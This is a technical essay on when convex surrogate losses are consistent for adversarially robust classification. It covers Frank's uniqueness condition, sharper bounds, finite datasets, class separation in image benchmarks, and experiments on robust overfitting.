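The paper prints the slope as 16σ²/D, which cannot be right. A probability has no units, but σ²/D is a length, so the printed value would change if we measured the same data in centimetres instead of metres. With σ = D = 1 it is 16, a safe overestimate of the true slope, 2.8. With σ = D = 0.1, which is the same picture at a tenth of the scale, it is 1.6, too small to be a valid bound. The straight line through zero with the correct slope is an upper bound for all r when D ≤ 2σ/√3. (The paper's condition, μ1 − μ0 ≤ √2σ, is slightly too weak when ε is small.)

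### Are these the best possible bounds?

Frank does not settle whether her bounds are optimal, and for losses in general this is unknown. For convex losses, a short calculation that is not from the literature gives sharper bounds.

Instead of following each class separately, consider everything the attack moves to a point x′. Suppose η* = 1/2 + r there, with r > 0. (The case η* < 1/2 is the mirror image.)

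If f(x′) is positive, the −1 data at x′ is misclassified, but the optimal classifier misclassifies it too. Let w be the share of the +1 data at x′ that the adversary could fool by moving it elsewhere. The excess robust error is then wη*. The worst loss is at least φ(0) for that share of the +1 data, and also for the −1 data, so the excess surrogate risk at x′ is at least wΨ(2r). If f(x′) is zero or negative, the excess robust error is at most η* and the excess surrogate risk is at least Ψ(2r). Either way, the error is at most

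(1/2 + r)/Ψ(2r)

times the surrogate risk. This ratio falls as r grows, so under Massart's condition on the attacked data,

R^ε(f) − min R^ε ≤ (1/2 + α) · s / [φ(0) − C_φ*(1/2 − α)]

For α = 1/4, the multiplier is 1.5 instead of 5.2 for the hinge loss, and 5.7 instead of 20 for the logistic loss. No smaller multiplier works. If every point in a ball of radius ε has label +1 with probability 1/2 + α, the functions ±1/n from the introduction have a robust error of 1, which is 1/2 + α above the optimum, and their surrogate risk tends to φ(0).

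In ordinary classification, the best multiplier has 2α in place of 1/2 + α. Choosing the wrong label at a nearly tied point adds almost no error in that setting, because the other label is wrong almost as often. With an adversary, a sign change near a tie can add errors on about half of the data involved.

The same argument works without Massart's condition. Points within r of a tie contribute at most 1/2 + r each, and the ratio above controls the rest, so for every r > 0

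R^ε(f) − min R^ε ≤ (1/2 + r) · [P*(|η* − 1/2| < r) + s/Ψ(2r)]

For the normal distributions and the logistic loss, the first term in the brackets is proportional to r and the second is about s/(2r²). The best choice of r makes the bound proportional to the cube root of s. Frank's bound shrinks more slowly, as the fourth root of s times a logarithmic factor. For the hinge loss, both bounds shrink as the square root of s, though Frank's again has an extra logarithmic factor.

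The cube root is the true rate for this example. Let the means be −1 and 1 with σ = 1, and take a function f with outputs ±1/n for |x| ≤ ℓ and the best possible outputs elsewhere. On that interval, f has the correct sign except that it is negative at ℓ and positive at −ℓ. For ℓ up to 2ε, these two wrong points let the adversary fool f on all the data that the optimal attack would move into the interval. A longer interval needs more wrong points. A given excess surrogate risk raises the robust error most when it comes from the data closest to a tie, so these functions are the worst possible in the limit. The table shows how much they can raise the robust error with an excess logistic risk of 0.001.

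| ε | D | Slope of P*(\|η* − 1/2\| ≤ r) at 0 | Lowest robust error | Highest robust error when s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.309 | 0.432 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.401 | 0.603 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 15.9 | 0.460 | 0.817 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 160 | 0.496 | 1 |

The classifier is unique in every row, and the robust error converges. But at ε = 0.99, a function can get everything wrong under attack with an excess logistic risk of 0.00005. At ε = 0.5, reducing s tenfold to 0.0001 still allows a robust error of 0.363. The general bound in Frank's paper is much looser. At the same radius, it drops below 1 only when s is below about 0.0000002.

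All these figures use a cut-off of zero. Choosing the cut-off after training, as Li and Telgarsky do, limits the excess robust error to about 0.03 in every row of the table when s = 0.001.

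## Does the condition matter for finite datasets and trained networks?

Frank's theorem assumes that the data has a density and that the learner can choose any measurable function. Neither holds in practice, since a training set consists of single points and a network of fixed size can compute only some functions. The lack of a density matters little, because counting ties still works, but the theorem no longer applies when the family of functions is restricted.

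### Data on single points

If half the data is at −ε with label −1 and the other half is at ε with label +1, the adversary can move both points to 0, so every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. Classifiers that predict +1 exactly on (0, ∞), on [0, ∞) or on the whole line all reach this minimum. Under attack, the first misclassifies the +1 point, and the other two misclassify the −1 point.

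Frank uses this example to show that equivalence up to degeneracy is not always transitive. The sets (0, ∞) and [0, ∞) are equivalent because they differ only at 0. The sets [0, ∞) and the whole line are also equivalent, because for any set between them the adversary can force an error on the −1 point but not on the +1 point. But (0, ∞) and the whole line are not equivalent. If we add the point −ε to (0, ∞), the classifier gets the −1 point wrong, and the adversary can still move the +1 point to 0, where the prediction is −1, so the robust error is 1.

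Uniqueness has two other criteria: all optimal sets have the same loss on class −1, and some optimal attack has no ties. These remain equivalent even when the data distribution has no density. Both fail here, and convex losses are not consistent. The function that equals 1/n at −ε and −1/n everywhere else has surrogate risk φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum φ(0) as n grows, but its robust error is 1 for every n.

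The earlier proof shows that zero tied mass under an attack that maximises R̄_φ is enough for consistency even if the data distribution has no density, but Frank's proof of the converse requires a density.

When the data lie on finitely many points and ε > 0, a short argument that is not from the literature gives the converse for convex losses. Suppose the attack that comes with η̂ leaves some tied mass. Then it moves mass from a +1 point u and a −1 point v to the same point m, where η̂ = 1/2. Choose another point m′ within reach of v, so close to m that every data point that can reach m′ can also reach m. Such a point exists because there are only finitely many data points, and those that cannot reach m cannot get arbitrarily close to it. Now take the surrogate minimiser that equals 0 at ties, and change its value to −1/n at m and 1/n at m′. This affects only data that could already reach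 the value 0, so the surrogate risk rises by at most φ(−1/n) − φ(0). But the adversary can now make the classifier misclassify both u and v, while an optimal classifier misclassifies only half of the mass they bring to m.

On a finite dataset, convex losses with a negative slope at 0 are therefore adversarially consistent exactly when there are no ties under attack. The same is true for the population of all 8-bit images of a given size, which is also finite and has no density.

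### Finding the ties in a dataset

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, give an algorithm that can find these ties, although they designed it to compute the lowest possible adversarial cross-entropy on a finite two-class dataset. With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss. They draw a graph that joins two points with opposite labels if the adversary can move both to the same place. For each point, let q be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the point's true label anywhere within the adversary's reach. For two joined points, the values of q add up to at most 1, because the probabilities of the two labels at the shared place add up to 1.

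The algorithm splits the dataset into blocks. Within a block, the optimal q for a point is the share of the block's mass that has the point's label. This share is η* for +1 points and 1 − η* for −1 points, so the tied points are exactly those with q = 1/2, which lie in blocks where the two classes have equal mass. Bhagoji and colleagues report running times of tens of seconds on standard image datasets.

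Data points usually have equal weight, which makes exact ties common. If a +1 point conflicts with one −1 point and neither conflicts with anything else, they tie. If the +1 point conflicts with two −1 points, the attack that maximises the logistic bound splits the +1 point's mass between them, and η* is 1/3.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

No ties are possible when the lowest robust error is zero, because if an attack could move mass from both classes to the same place, every classifier would misclassify some of it. So when the robust error can be zero, for instance when the classes lie more than 2ε apart, any loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also consistent under attack. With point masses, a distance of exactly 2ε may not be enough, as the example with points at −ε and ε shows.

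In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in four image datasets. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image from another class.

| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
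|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, does so by the smallest margin. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also reports separations larger than the attack size, but notes that an image can still be closer to another class than to its own.

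Yang and colleagues removed a few images before reaching these figures. One SVHN image appears twice, once labelled as a one and once as a five, and Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs. A duplicate with two labels is a tie at any radius, unless other images within 2ε break it. If no other image is that close, convex losses are, strictly speaking, inconsistent for telling SVHN's ones from its fives. But the harm is tiny, because a minimising sequence can get both copies wrong under attack where an optimal classifier gets one wrong, out of a full training set of 73,257 images.

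For separated classes, Yang and colleagues also give an explicit function that resists attack:

f(x) = [dist(x, −1 data) − dist(x, +1 data)] / (2r)

where 2r is the distance between the classes. Within ε of any training point, f has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 − ε/r. For two classes of CIFAR-10 this is at least 0.7, so the function 10f already has an adversarial logistic risk below 0.001 on the training set. Larger multiples bring the risk as close to zero as we like.

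These datasets have nine or ten classes, and Frank leaves consistency with more than two classes as an open problem. But the zero-error case extends to any number of classes. If a classifier gets an image wrong, it assigns the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy on that image is at least ln 2. The robust error on separated data is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy divided by ln 2.

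Networks can reach such low errors on real images. To test whether standard architectures can be both accurate and robust, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. The networks' accuracy under attack was 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Training minimised a sum of ordinary and worst-case convex losses. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because attacks can miss errors, but the result is what the theory predicts for separated data.

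### A sample and its population

Consistency on a training set concerns only the robust error on that set. A loss can be consistent for the training set but not for the population it was drawn from, or the reverse.

Suppose images have 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides each image's label. In a sample of 50,000 such images, the chance that any two with opposite labels lie within 0.9 of each other is about 1 in 40,000. The sample is therefore almost certainly separated, and a convex loss works perfectly on it. But in the population the two classes have the same distribution, so all the data is tied for every ε, and a minimising sequence can have a robust error of 1 even though 1/2 is possible.

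A sample can also have ties when the population has none. For two equally weighted normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the optimal classifier is unique at ε = 0.5. But if we draw one point from each class, the two points are within 2ε of each other about 22% of the time. When they are, they form a tie, and convex losses are inconsistent on that sample.

The measured distances are therefore weak evidence about the population by themselves, since points in high dimensions tend to be far apart whatever their labels. Yang and colleagues address part of this concern by assigning random labels to the same images. The classes were then closer together than with the true labels, so the separation reflects real differences between the classes as well as the number of pixels. They also caution that their measurements don't imply perfect robustness on the population. For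 clean benchmarks like these, it is reasonable to think that images from different classes may come close in the population, but rarely enough that none do in the test sets. If such pairs are rare, ties are rare too, and the harm ties cause can't exceed half their probability mass.

### Linear models and networks of fixed size

If the learner is restricted to a family of functions, the lowest surrogate risk in that family may be well above the lowest over all functions. A sequence whose surrogate risk approaches the family's lowest value is then not a minimising sequence in the sense of the theorem, so uniqueness gives no guarantee about the sequence's robust error.

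For example, let ε = 0.5 and place the data at three points on the line.

| Position | Mass with label −1 | Mass with label +1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The adversary cannot bring data from different positions together, so η* is 0, 1 and 2/3 at the three points. There are no ties, and the hinge loss is adversarially consistent for this distribution. Predicting +1 to the right of 0 is optimal, with a robust error of 0.05.

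If only linear functions f(x) = ax + b are allowed, the family still contains 2x, which gives the optimal classifier. A linear function needs a slope of at least 2 to keep a margin of 1 under attack at both −1 and 1. But the adversary can move the data labeled −1 from position 10 to 10.5, where 2x equals 21. That 5% of the data alone adds 0.05 · 22 = 1.1 to the risk of 2x. The constant function 1 has a risk of 2 · 0.45 = 0.9, which is the lowest in the family. It predicts +1 everywhere, so its robust error is 0.45.

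Without an adversary, the best linear function for the hinge loss is f(x) = x, which has the optimal error of 0.05. The attack forces a steeper slope, which makes the hinge loss on the mislabelled data at 10 too large. This failure comes from the restriction to linear functions, not from ties. The lowest hinge risk over all functions is 0.1, and every linear function has a much higher risk.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* argues that ordinary consistency is not relevant when functions are restricted to a family H. It proposes *H-consistency* instead, which means that minimising the surrogate within H also minimises the error within H. It cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that are H-consistent, but not consistent over all functions, performed significantly better than a loss with the reverse property. For linear models under attack, *Algorithms for Adversarially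 Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports claims that no convex loss is calibrated (calibration is a pointwise property related to consistency). Awasthi and colleagues have disputed those claims.

A neural network of fixed size is also a restricted family of classifiers, so the lowest robust error over all classifiers is only a lower bound on the network's error, as Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained with the test images suggest that size is not a major obstacle on these benchmarks. Li and Telgarsky's earlier result avoids the problem by letting the network grow with the amount of data.

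### What experiments show

No published experiment seems to test directly whether trained networks fail in the way the theorem describes. Some researchers do blame the surrogate loss for weaknesses of adversarial training. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) make the fullest case in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. They try to explain *robust overfitting*, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks partway through training and then falls.

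Robey and colleagues argue that cross-entropy may be the wrong quantity for an adversary to maximise. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and every other class 0.10 or less. At the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and one other class 0.51, which makes its answer wrong. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so the adversary chooses the first, where the network's answer is still right.

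Their alternative, BETA, runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, maximising the amount by which the network's output for that class exceeds its output for the true class. BETA then keeps the most successful attack, and the network still trains on the cross-entropy at the point that attack found.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and ε = 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their five attacks, for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the last checkpoint of training. PGD is the standard method, and TRADES and MART are established variants. All four methods used ten attack steps in training.

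| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA | 44.3% | 44.1% |

BETA loses almost no robust accuracy by the end of training, while the other methods lose between 2 and 4 percentage points. At the best checkpoint, however, the four methods are within 1.5 points of each other. Choosing a better target for the attack therefore seems to reduce robust overfitting, at least for this network and dataset, but it does not raise the best robust accuracy much.

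Frank's theorem relies on a different mechanism. The example with ten classes needs at least three. With two classes, the loss rises whenever the margin falls, so an adversary who maximises the loss always finds an error if one is within reach. BETA's attack then has the same target as the standard attack, and an exact version of BETA would minimise the same risk and fail on the same distributions.

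Robust overfitting is also a difference between performance on training and test data. The training classes in CIFAR-10 are far enough apart that a convex loss is consistent on the training set, so the failure the theorem describes cannot occur there. It could still occur on the population, but to demonstrate it, an experiment would have to show the surrogate risk on new data approaching its minimum while the robust error does not. The results for BETA don't show this. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy under attack, and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, narrowed the gaps for two of the robust training methods. This suggests that much of the remaining error comes from poor generalisation.

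Bhagoji and colleagues provide the closest evidence for the theorem's mechanism. They compared the training losses of adversarially trained networks with the lowest possible values on the same data. The networks came close to the optimal cross-entropy, but their robust error was much further from its optimum. They conclude that the surrogate is only part of the cause.

When there are ties, the theorem predicts near-optimal loss with far-from-optimal robust error. If the classes are separated, the robust error is at most 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 times the cross-entropy, so a much larger ratio should appear only at radii where the classes conflict. Near-ties produce the same pattern as ties, even when the optimal classifier is unique. Points that are hard to classify even without an adversary can also produce it. To distinguish these cases, we would need to know how much of the data is tied and whether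 the networks' outputs on that data change sign close to zero.
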